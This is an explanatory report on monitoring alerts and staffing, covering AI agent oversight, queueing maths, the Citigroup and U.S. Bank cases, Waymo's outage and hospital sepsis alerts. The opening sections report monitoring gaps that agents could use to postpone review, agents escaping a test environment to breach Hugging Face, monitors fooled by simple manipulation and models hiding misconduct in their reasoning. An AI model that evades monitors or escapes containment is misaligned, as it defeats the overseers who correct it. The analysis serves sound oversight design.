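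A case can also be missed before it reaches the first layer. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed, because the system skipped the points where an agent condenses its earlier work to save space. The monitor also ran only when an agent returned control to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone its review indefinitely. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses, and its reviewer now checks whenever an agent condenses its work. METR and Redwood did not evaluate the later changes.

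There was a similar gap in monitoring when agents broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour through a strengthened version of its monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team at a point about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before the breach. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay itself and had strengthened the system after studying this incident, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

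False alarms also limit when people receive alerts. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page a responder at any hour. Other alerts page people only during office hours, and paging is switched off for internal Codex traffic. OpenAI says it is working on an automatic pause that takes effect if nobody rules out a critical alert within 30 minutes. Until that is in place, every automated layer could correctly flag a serious problem with Codex without anyone being paged.

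### Why people misjudge alerts

A case that reaches a person usually comes with an automated verdict, and people tend to accept such verdicts even when the evidence contradicts them, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans on a standard scale of suspicion. Each scan came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, and some ratings were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

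The task is similar to triage because both involve checking a severity rating against evidence. Experience helped, but when the automated suggestion was wrong, even the experts were wrong more than half the time. An operator could reduce these errors by showing responders the evidence and asking for a provisional judgement before revealing the automated one. This takes longer, so it suits serious alerts better than a queue of hundreds.

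People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything give up searching sooner. The exact rates will not carry over to responders, who spend a few minutes reading logs and claim files rather than glancing at a picture. But someone who has closed 99 false alarms will plausibly examine the hundredth alert less thoroughly.

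This should be a small problem in the insurer's ordinary queue, where 40% of alerts are real. The danger is greater for the most severe alerts, because a responder may never have seen a real one. Planting realistic test cases among the alerts makes apparent problems more common and measures how many the responders catch. The test cases must be hard to recognise as tests, or responders will learn to spot only those.

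People who approve requests all day may also start to approve them out of habit. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, which is consistent with habit but doesn't prove it. If only one request in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A reviewer who refused 3% of requests at random would approve 97% and catch almost none of the dangerous ones. Telling careful reviewers from careless ones requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

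Anthropic's experiment with planted commands met that condition, and its testers approved most of the dangerous ones. Some may not have recognised the danger. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and habit or tiredness is a more likely cause of that decline than a lack of expertise, because people do not lose expertise during a session.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

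On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's UK trading firm meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA (2024), one of the UK's financial regulators, the trader typed in the field for the number of units instead of the one for the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The trader then clicked through a list of warnings and sent $189 billion of unintended share sales to a trading algorithm.

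At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The Bank of England found that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which a trader could override without reviewing them all. The trader did so without noticing the mistake.

Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket. The trader then gave final confirmation in a second window, even though it showed the total value. Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion in total, and the rest went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the day. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares that it should not have sold, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million.

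Nobody at Knight Capital had to read the warnings. Citigroup's warnings reached the right person before the trade, but their format made them hard to use. Reading all 711 warnings at two seconds each would have taken 24 minutes, although nearly all of them presumably came from the same mistake. A single line comparing the order with the trader's usual order size would have been more informative.

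Better wording might not have been enough, since the second window did show the total. The trader may have confirmed it out of habit, in haste or after misreading the number, but which of these happened is not clear from the regulators' account. The hard blocks worked because they did not depend on the trader's attention. This suggests that an operator should set a few limits that the person handling the alert cannot waive alone.

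Another lesson from the fines, according to the law firm Linklaters, is that monitoring teams should see related orders together so that they do not release some and hold others by mistake. The insurer could likewise combine 30 storm-damage alerts into one that shows the pattern. But a responder who dismisses the combined alert would dismiss all 30, including any that had a different cause.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

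Sometimes people agree that an alert is real but dispute how serious it must be to justify a drastic response. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. OpenAI later said in a letter to a Canadian minister that human reviewers then had to decide whether the account broke its usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. The company banned the account but did not refer it, because it did not find "credible and imminent planning".

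About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the Canadian police about the user, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Newser adds that some of the employees had pushed to contact the police. In February 2026 the user attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Police allege that she killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

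The automated flag, the human review and the escalation to management all worked as intended, so the outcome depended on the threshold, which OpenAI has described in slightly different ways. The letter refers to planning, while Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's criticism of the decision, quotes the policy as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". A person can pose a serious risk without describing a plan, so the choice of wording could change the result for a borderline account.

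The case for a high threshold rests on privacy and on how rare attackers are. Many people write about violence because they are working on a novel, are angry or are frightened by their own thoughts. Suppose one in 10,000 flagged accounts belongs to a future attacker, and reviewers refer 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. Out of a million flagged accounts, they would refer 90 attackers and about 10,000 other people. Those 10,000 could face a police visit over a private conversation, and others might stop discussing violent thoughts with anyone who could help them.

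The case for a low threshold is that the harm would be severe and permanent. Even a small chance of a mass killing can justify a considerable intrusion, just as a 5% probability justified pausing the insurer's system. The police may also know things the company does not, such as whether the person has weapons or a history of threats. A referral can start with an officer checking records for this information, which is far less intrusive than an arrest.

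The requirement that the danger be imminent seems the hardest to defend. It makes sense for an emergency call, but a company that sees only conversations will rarely learn when someone intends to act, and in this case about eight months passed. A threshold based on credible danger, with trained reviewers and a limited first disclosure, could catch more such cases without sending the police every violent story, though it would still produce many mistaken referrals. This does not show that OpenAI's reviewers misapplied their rule, since the conversations are not public and hindsight makes them look more alarming.

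The ban stopped the user from continuing on that account, but it also meant the operator could gather no further evidence from it. An operator that bans someone it considers dangerous should weigh this loss when deciding whether to refer the case.

### Whether AI systems should do the triage

The main argument for automated triage is that OpenAI's agents produce more than people could read. An investigating agent can go through a long history in the time a person needs to find the relevant file. Automated triage also protects privacy because human reviewers see only the interactions that appear problematic, as SecurityBrief New Zealand notes of OpenAI's earlier monitor.

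Critics worry that an AI judge will make the same mistakes as the system it monitors. The insurer's judge misses 40 of the 200 wrong decisions each day. Adding a second judge with the same miss rate, and letting either one raise an alert, would cut that to about eight if the two judges' mistakes were unrelated. If the second judge made the same mistakes as the first, all 40 would still be missed. For example, the claims system and both judges might misread the same new exclusion in the storm-damage policy. A claims handler who knew the exclusion's purpose could spot the error in the first file.

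An agent might also mislead its monitor deliberately. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found that very basic attempts at manipulation fooled the monitors, which are weaker models than the ones they watch. OpenAI has found that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model catch significantly more cases than those built on two sister models, Terra and Luna, though it had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol. An operator that chooses a different model from the agent's to avoid shared mistakes may therefore get a less capable monitor.

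Training can also make monitors that read an agent's reasoning less reliable. If it penalises a model whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. OpenAI tries to avoid this by leaving a model's rewards unchanged when a monitor flags it. But the company also says advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals.

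These objections are good reasons not to let a second model's opinion settle a serious case. They are weaker against automated triage that uses different evidence, such as network logs, because an agent's misleading explanation does not change the record of its connections. User complaints are another separate source of evidence. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood deteriorated were about twice as likely to break its published rules for model behaviour. However, AI judges identified those violations, so the finding could omit violations that such judges tend to miss. Customers also will not complain about a refusal if they do not realise it was wrong.

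Without automated triage, most activity would usually go unexamined because there is too much for people to review. It makes sense to let AI systems sort and investigate routine alerts, as long as people see the underlying records in severe cases and regularly check some of the alerts that the AI systems closed.

### Rechecking dismissed cases

Rechecking a random sample of dismissed alerts shows how often responders dismiss alerts by mistake. Suppose the insurer's responders dismiss 250 of the 400 daily alerts, ten of them by mistake. A second person who rechecks 50 of the dismissed alerts at random will find about two mistakes a day. Within a few weeks, the insurer would know roughly how common these mistakes are, which claim types they involve and whether they are increasing. The second person should not see the first responder's verdict, because it could influence their judgment just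 as an automated verdict could.

This sample leaves out decisions the judge never flagged. To find mistakes the judge missed, the insurer also has to sample the other 14,000 decisions, which contain 40 of them. Only one in 350 of these decisions is wrong, compared with one in 25 of the dismissed alerts, so reviewers have to read far more files to find each mistake. A 5% sample would add 700 files a day, which is more than the total number of alerts, and would find two mistakes on average and none on about one day in eight.

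A small sample is likely to miss rare problems. If an operator checks 5% of cases, a problem has to occur 59 times for there to be a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic checks part of its internal traffic at a rate of only 0.2%, according to Diario TI, which raises that number to about 1,500. This traffic included the incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. An operator has to examine every case of an action that could do serious harm the first time it happens.

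A recheck also depends on whether the reviewer can recognise the mistake. Someone who reads refused claims one at a time can uphold each refusal and miss that the refusal rate has doubled, so the insurer has to compare rates across segments as well as reread files. Some mistakes are not yet visible in the file. If a second team at OpenAI had reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account in July 2025 under the same threshold, it would have read the same conversations and might well have reached the same decision.

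## How many people the alerts require

Careful triage takes time, so an operator with too few people for its alerts will dismiss some hurriedly or leave some unopened. The number of people it needs depends on how many alerts the monitor raises, how long each takes to check and how soon someone has to answer. If alerts need a quick answer at any hour, even a team that receives only a few a week may need someone available overnight.

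### From error rates to reviewers

An operator can estimate the volume of alerts before it turns a monitor on:

alerts = cases × (error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of wrong decisions that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that it flags. The first term of the sum gives the true alerts, and the second gives the false ones.

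The insurer's current judge raises 400 alerts a day. Suppose the insurer switches to a cheaper judge that raises more false alarms. If 1% of the 14,400 daily decisions are wrong, the new judge catches 80% of those 144 wrong decisions, or about 115. It also flags 5% of the 14,256 correct ones, or about 713. The total is 828 alerts a day, of which 14% are wrong decisions (the judge's precision). At six minutes each, the alerts take 83 hours to read, so the insurer needs 12 reviewers who each have seven productive hours a day.

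With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the total would fall to about 258 alerts and the insurer would need four reviewers. Making the claims system more accurate would reduce alerts much less. If it made half as many mistakes, the judge would still raise 774 alerts, because nearly all of them concern correct decisions.

The insurer has to employ more than the twelve reviewers on duty each day. Claims arrive seven days a week and take 580 hours a week to read. After holidays, illness and training, a full-time employee might have 32 productive hours a week, so the work would take about 18 employees.

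The insurer can measure most of these inputs by timing its reviewers and counting the false alarms they find. The detection rate is harder to measure because it depends on mistakes that nobody flagged. According to Tarre, OpenAI also cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor for its internal coding agents misses in real work. An error in the detection rate hardly affects the staffing estimate. If the insurer's judge caught only 40% of wrong decisions, the reviewers would have 770 alerts instead of 828 and would probably not notice the difference, but missed mistakes would triple from 29 to 86 a day.

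### Why alerts wait even when staff can keep up

Twelve reviewers can clear 828 alerts by the end of the day, which is soon enough for most claims. Urgent alerts can't wait that long, and they may arrive when no responder is free.

Suppose one responder handles the insurer's urgent alerts. They take 20 minutes on average and arrive at an average rate of 2.4 an hour, so the responder is busy 80% of the time. Queueing theory gives the resulting delay under some simplifying assumptions. Alerts arrive at random and independently of each other, and the responder takes them in order. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, which means many short cases and a few long ones. If λ is the number of alerts arriving per hour (2.4), μ is the number one responder can handle per hour (3) and ρ is λ/μ, the share of time the responder is busy (0.8), then:

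average wait = ρ / (μ − λ) = 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33 hours, or 80 minutes

share of alerts waiting longer than *t* hours = ρ × e^−(μ − λ)*t*

By the second formula, 59% of alerts (0.8 × e^−0.3) would wait more than half an hour before a responder with this workload opened them. That is already longer than OpenAI allows for ruling out a critical alert.

Delays grow quickly as the responder's spare time runs out:

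| Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait | Waiting over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 20 minutes | 24% |
| 2.4 | 80% | 80 minutes | 59% |
| 2.7 | 90% | 3 hours | 77% |
| 2.85 | 95% | 6 hours 20 minutes | 88% |

Going from 80% to 90% takes only one more alert every three hours or so, but it more than doubles the average wait.

Adding a second responder to the same queue cuts the average wait from 80 minutes to just under four. With *a* = λ/μ = 0.8, the chance that a new alert finds both responders busy is *a*²/(2 + *a*), or 23%. The share of alerts waiting longer than *t* hours is that figure multiplied by e^(−(2μ − λ)*t*), which is about 4% for half an hour. Each responder is now free 60% of the time, so a manager who looked only at how busy they were might conclude that one of them was unnecessary.

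Real queues are usually worse than this because alerts come in bursts. Suppose 24 alerts arrive together every ten hours, which is still an average of 2.4 an hour, and each takes exactly 20 minutes. Two responders need four hours to clear each burst. The average wait is 110 minutes, and 20 of the 24 alerts wait longer than half an hour. The share of late responses rises from 4% to 83% with the same staff and average workload.

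Long investigations also delay the alerts queued behind them. In the example with one responder and random arrivals, the average wait would fall from 80 minutes to 40 if every alert took exactly 20 minutes, but it would rise above 80 if most alerts took five minutes and a few took all day. An operator can reduce these delays by passing long cases to someone else, so that the responder is free for the next alert.

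### Keeping one seat filled day and night

Someone has to be available even when there are no alerts. A week has 168 hours, so if each person works 32 productive hours, keeping one seat filled at all times takes just over five people, and keeping two filled takes between ten and eleven.

Having someone on duty at every hour can take far more staff than the alerts themselves require, as OpenAI's early figures show. According to Tarre, the 1,000 or so moderate-severity alerts about its internal coding agents came from five months of monitoring and tens of millions of sessions. At roughly seven alerts a day and 20 minutes each, they would take about 15 hours a week, or half of one person's job. Round-the-clock coverage would need five people, who would spend little of their time on alerts.

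The result depends heavily on how long each investigation takes. If each took six hours, the same 1,000 alerts would require between eight and nine people. The result also depends on how many alerts the monitor raises. At the false-alarm rate of the insurer's cheaper judge, ten million sessions would have produced about 500,000 alerts. OpenAI's layers of automated triage should keep the number down as its monitoring expands.

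Round-the-clock cover can still be worth paying for when an alert is urgent. When a model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI's team responded in three minutes, quickly enough to investigate while the run was still going, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If the alert had arrived at midnight and nobody had read it until nine, the model might have had internet access all night.

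A cheaper arrangement is to have people on call, free to sleep or cook dinner as long as they answer a page. Google's guidance *Being On-Call*, first published in 2015, describes how its reliability engineers do this. They typically have to be ready to work on the system within five minutes for urgent services and 30 minutes for others. Two engineers are on call at a time, one often as a backup, and nobody should spend more than 25% of their time on call. With week-long shifts, each engineer serves one week in four, so a team at a single site needs at least eight people. Because night shifts harm people's health, Google prefers to divide the work between two sites in different time zones, with at least six people at each.

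A team can also be too large. Google wants every engineer to be on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who rarely deal with a live system lose confidence in their ability to fix it, or become overconfident. With two people on call each week, a 13-week quarter has 26 places. A team of more than 26 could not give everyone a week on call, and a team of more than 13 could not give everyone two.

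### How much one person can handle

On-call work of this kind is sustainable only if pages are rare. Google found that an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, repairing the damage and writing a review. It therefore sets a limit of two incidents in a 12-hour shift, and expects most shifts to have none. Google's *On-Call*, a later handbook chapter, repeats this limit. An incident includes all the alerts with the same underlying cause, and Google advises grouping these into a single page.

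Control rooms in refineries and chemical plants have limits on the number of individual alarms. The best known come from EEMUA 191, a guide published by an association of industrial equipment users. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) lists the limits from the guide's 1999 edition. In normal running, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and an average of more than ten in the same period is very likely to be unacceptable. After a major upset, fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes should be manageable. More than 100 in that time is excessive, and the operator will probably stop using the alarm system. The guide is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (EEMUA, 2024).

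Chemical Engineering converts the limits for normal running into about 150 alarms a day as acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. The operator has to notice each alarm, investigate it, decide what to do, act and check that the action worked. Plants have far exceeded these limits. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

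The limit for upsets has some experimental support. In an earlier study that Reising and Montgomery describe, researchers filmed operators dealing with simulated emergencies and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. Other research suggested that people should not be busy for more than 80% of the available time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives about one minute per alarm, or ten alarms in ten minutes.

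Few plants kept to that limit. Reising and Montgomery collected alarm records from 37 operator consoles, each covering the part of a plant that one person normally runs. About a third met the recommendation for normal running. Only two came close to the one for upsets, and the researchers could not tell whether those two had experienced a serious upset. Twenty-four consoles had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The companies had mostly supplied records from their better consoles, so the industry was probably doing worse overall.

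The insurer can't adopt these figures directly, because reading a claim file takes several minutes and a control-room operator also has to run a plant between alarms. But the 80% ceiling probably applies to both. The estimate of 12 reviewers assumed that they would read files for seven hours without a break. If they should be busy for only 80% of that time, the insurer needs 15 on duty each day.

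The separate limits for normal operation and for emergencies are also worth copying, because a monthly average could seem manageable even if staff cannot cope on the day of an emergency.

### U.S. Bank's alert caps

An operator that has more alerts than its staff can read may be tempted to raise the threshold until they can read them all. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, describes how U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, did this for years with the software that monitored its customers' transactions for money laundering.

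From at least 2009 until July 2014, the bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. It also capped the number of alerts from the six rules, out of 22, that generated the most. Investigators read the alerts and filed a suspicious activity report with the government where the law required one. In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts the investigators worked on depended increasingly on staffing levels alone.

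The bank had good evidence that the caps were too low. From 2007 it ran below-threshold tests, in which investigators examined a sample of the alerts just under the cut-off. The cut-off would have been reasonable if hardly any of them had deserved a report. In November 2011 the bank's staff found that an average of 50% of the transactions tested over the previous year had led to a report. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, reports that the tests regularly found reportable activity in more than 25% of cases, and in as many as 80%.

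Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. Its anti-money-laundering officer had warned in 2009 that the staff were "stretched dangerously thin", and its regulator had repeatedly told the bank that it should not fit its monitoring to the size of its staff. The bank took steps to hide the caps from the regulator.

Another U.S. Bank rule prevented an account from generating a new alert under the same system for 90 days after the last one, however suspicious its later activity was. Google's advice to group related alerts is similar, but it applies to alerts with the same cause, while the bank's rule also blocked alerts about new activity. A limited review of three of the bank's monitoring rules produced an estimate that the 90-day rule had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth investigating.

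The bank later reviewed several samples of old transactions, most covering six months each. The review produced 24,179 new alerts and led to 2,121 late reports, which covered more than $700 million. About 9% of the new alerts led to a report, compared with half in the earlier tests. One likely reason is that the tests sampled alerts just under the cut-off, where the most suspicious unread cases would be. The later review also covered other failings, such as transfers by people who were not the bank's customers. The 50% figure therefore probably overstates what investigators would have found among all the suppressed alerts, though missing 2,121 reports was still a serious failure.

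Over six months, those alerts would have added about 31 a week to each of the 30 investigators' workloads. The bank avoided that expense, but in February 2018 it and its parent company agreed to pay a total of $613 million to four US authorities, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). FinCEN's penalty was $185 million, but it gave credit for payments under the criminal settlement, so its share of the total was $70 million. FinCEN later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000 and found that the bank had too few staff to review even the reduced number of alerts.

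### When a higher threshold is justified

Raising the alert threshold hides a staffing gap by preventing a visible backlog. If the insurer went from 12 reviewers to four, hundreds of unread alerts would pile up every day and somebody would ask why. If it also raised the threshold so that the judge flagged only 1% of correct decisions and caught 60% of wrong ones, there would be 229 alerts a day, which four reviewers can finish. Everything the manager normally sees would improve, including precision, which would rise from 14% to 38%, but the number of missed mistakes would double from 29 to 58 a day.

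An improved judge might also flag only 1% of correct decisions but still catch 80% of the wrong ones. The team shrinks to four either way, so the insurer can tell the two changes apart only by examining the decisions the judge no longer flags.

The insurer then has to decide whether the alerts removed by the higher threshold were worth reading. If a reviewer costs $50 an hour, a six-minute check costs $5. Correcting a wrong refusal costs $200, as in the earlier example, so an alert is worth reading if it is more than 2.5% likely to be real. The higher threshold removes 599 alerts a day, of which 29, or nearly 5%, are real. Reading them would cost about $3,000 and save about $5,800, so the threshold is too high. If only 1% had been real, the insurer could have justified dropping them on cost, at least for mistakes that are modest and easy to correct.

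Reading a random sample of 119 dropped alerts would take about 12 hours. If at least 2.5% of the dropped alerts were real, the sample would have at least a 95% chance of including a real case, so finding none would be fairly strong evidence that the threshold was reasonable. The insurer would have to repeat the test regularly, because new policy wording or a new kind of fraud can change the result. It would also have to act on what it found, which U.S. Bank did not do.

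There is a reasonable case for limiting alerts to the number staff can review. Overloaded reviewers miss things, and a team that reads 200 alerts carefully may find more mistakes than one that rushes through 800. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, 71% report burnout, and critical warnings regularly go unnoticed. Hiring also takes months, and the insurer has to manage its alerts in the meantime.

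But the insurer can limit what its staff read without hiding the rest. It can rank alerts by likely harm, have staff read as many as they can from the top, and record the others as unread. Reviewers get the same manageable workload, and the manager can still see how many alerts went unread. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend something similar for monitoring as a whole. They want companies to watch high-stakes systems more closely than harmless ones, and complain that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets. Ranking is a sensible temporary measure, but it becomes harder to defend if the unread alerts include serious cases and the insurer isn't hiring more reviewers.

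### Waymo's queue in the San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. The cars could handle unlit traffic lights, but in some cases they were waiting for a person to confirm their planned actions.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes a team of "fleet response" agents who answer requests from cars in unusual situations. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation. On the day of the outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights, and so many sent requests at around the same time that a backlog formed. The delayed answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed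 streets. Waymo then paused its service in the area and sent the cars back to their depots in waves.

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account supports him. The company said its procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, but acknowledged that it had to adapt the procedure to the fleet's current size.

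Waymo could not have foreseen this from average demand. Suppose an operator has 1,000 systems and each needs help 1% of the time, so ten need it on average. If their problems are unrelated, more than 20 will need help at once less than 0.2% of the time, and 20 staff will almost always be enough. If the problems have a common cause, all 1,000 may need help together 1% of the time and none the rest of the time. The average is still ten, but 20 staff would be overwhelmed whenever the systems needed help and idle otherwise.

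Waymo's account does not include the number of requests or of people on duty, so this example uses invented figures to show how such a queue behaves. Five people answer questions from 800 cars, and each answer takes a minute. Normally each car sends a question once every four hours, so the team receives 200 questions an hour and can answer 300. In a power cut, each car sends one after every ten minutes of driving. The team can release only five cars a minute, so about 50 are moving at any time and the other 750 wait about two and a half hours for an answer.

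Doubling the team to ten would get only 100 cars moving. Reducing the number of questions would be more effective. If the cars had information about the power cut and sent questions 95% less often, the original five people could keep up and nearly all 800 cars would be moving. Waymo took this approach when it began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

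That solution carries some of the same risk as a higher alert threshold, because it removes checks that Waymo had added out of caution. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars handle dark traffic lights well, but staff confirmed the car's plan in an unknown number of them. The most useful evidence would be how often staff rejected a car's plan. If they almost never did, the checks added little besides delay.

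More staff would also not have helped any car they could not reach. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut disabled mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, and warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block streets in an earthquake or fire. According to Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, some cars were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free particular cars before others could move, and a queue that treats every request separately is badly suited to that.

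The insurer could face a similar surge if a faulty update led its judge to flag nearly every storm-damage claim. At 100 an hour and six minutes each, those alerts alone would occupy ten reviewers, all finding the same fault. Control-room operators call this an alarm flood. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, defines it as a period with more alarms than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

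The insurer could apply a similar rule to each segment. With the cheaper judge, storm damage normally produces about one alert every ten minutes, so ten alerts in ten minutes would almost certainly have a common cause. The software could then combine them into a single page and pause the AI system for storm-damage claims. The responder would have one incident to investigate and the reviewers could continue with the other alerts, but people would still have to decide the storm-damage claims during the pause.

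## Whether assigned responders improve results: evidence from hospitals

Having enough people to answer every alert is worthwhile only if their responses reduce harm. Hospitals have some of the best data on this because many use software that warns when a patient is getting worse, they differ in who responds, and they record which patients die. Many of the alerts concern sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that early antibiotics can often control.

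### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied Advance Alert Monitor, a programme at the US health system Kaiser Permanente. Every hour, its software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. It raises an alert if that risk reaches 8%. At this threshold, it produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches about half of those who deteriorate.

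The alerts go to specially trained nurses working remotely, and ward staff do not see them. A remote nurse reads the patient's record and contacts the hospital's rapid-response nurse, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor can then start a rescue plan, which may include intensive care, or arrange palliative care. Rapid-response nurses are on duty day and night and have no regular patients of their own. The remote nurses continue to follow each case and check that the hospital completes the agreed steps.

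Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals, one or a few at a time, between August 2016 and January 2019, so the researchers could compare hospitals that had started with those that had not. They calculated risk scores from patient records at the hospitals still waiting to identify patients who would have triggered an alert. The comparison group also included patients from the year before the first hospital started.

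Of the patients whose alerts led to a response, 15.8% died within 30 days, against 20.4% of the comparison group. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, trends over time and other differences, mortality was 16% lower (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The researchers estimate that the alerts and responses prevented three deaths per 1,000 ward patients. Patients who did not trigger an alert had about the same mortality as before, so the extra attention to others does not seem to have harmed them.

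The lower mortality is encouraging, but the study was not a randomised trial. Kaiser drew lots only for the order of the first three hospitals and chose the rest for practical reasons. The researchers also found no consistent differences in treatment or monitoring that could explain the lower mortality, and they could not rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture as the cause.

The study also compared the whole programme with having no alerts. At two pilot hospitals, Kaiser had displayed the risk scores to clinicians on a dashboard instead of using remote nurses. Comparing the two arrangements would have shown more about the effect of assigned responders, but the main analysis excluded the pilot hospitals because they had followed a different procedure.

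### Alerts that come too late or are usually wrong

The best-known disappointing result concerns a sepsis alert from the software company Epic. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's sepsis model, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the original version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. NHLBI, a US government health institute, reports that the model missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients. At those rates, about 6,900 stays had an alert, and 843 (12%) of them involved sepsis.

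Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of Epic's model, not whether anyone responded to its alerts or whether patients did better. Their results are therefore no evidence for or against any way of answering alerts, and comparing them with Kaiser's results doesn't show that responders explain why Kaiser succeeded and Epic's model failed. Kaiser's software also missed about half of its cases, although it was predicting a different outcome.

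Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. It measured how often the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, where guessing would score 0.5. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.63 for the original in Michigan. But precision was still low and the number of alerts still high.

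Low precision can undermine even a good response arrangement. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It also reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when researchers restricted it to data from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. The model relied partly on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, so a responder who answers such an alert within a minute may still have nothing to add.

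A randomised trial at a US teaching hospital, published in 2019, had the same difficulty. Its software paged a crisis nurse, who had intensive-care training and whose only job was to help with deteriorating patients. On medical wards it also paged the patient's doctors. For a randomly chosen group of patients, the software recorded the alert but sent no page. Within three hours, 35.0% of patients whose alerts were sent had a new order for antibiotics, compared with 36.7% of those whose alerts were only recorded. In-hospital mortality at 30 days was 6.2% and 6.8% respectively.

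The hospital had a dedicated responder, staff training and a standard procedure, and about 60% of the alerts were correct, yet the trial detected no benefit. One likely reason is that two thirds of the patients were already receiving antibiotics when the alert went off. Doctors also disagreed with the recommended treatment. In a survey about 26 correct alerts, only two doctors had given the recommended amount of fluid, and the most common reason for not doing so was concern about giving the patient too much.

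The trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect on deaths, because the hospital ended it after 1,123 of a planned 3,000 patients so that everyone could have the alert. A rough calculation from its results gives a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 percentage points fewer deaths to 2.3 points more. A relative reduction as large as Kaiser's would have been about 1.1 points, well within that range.

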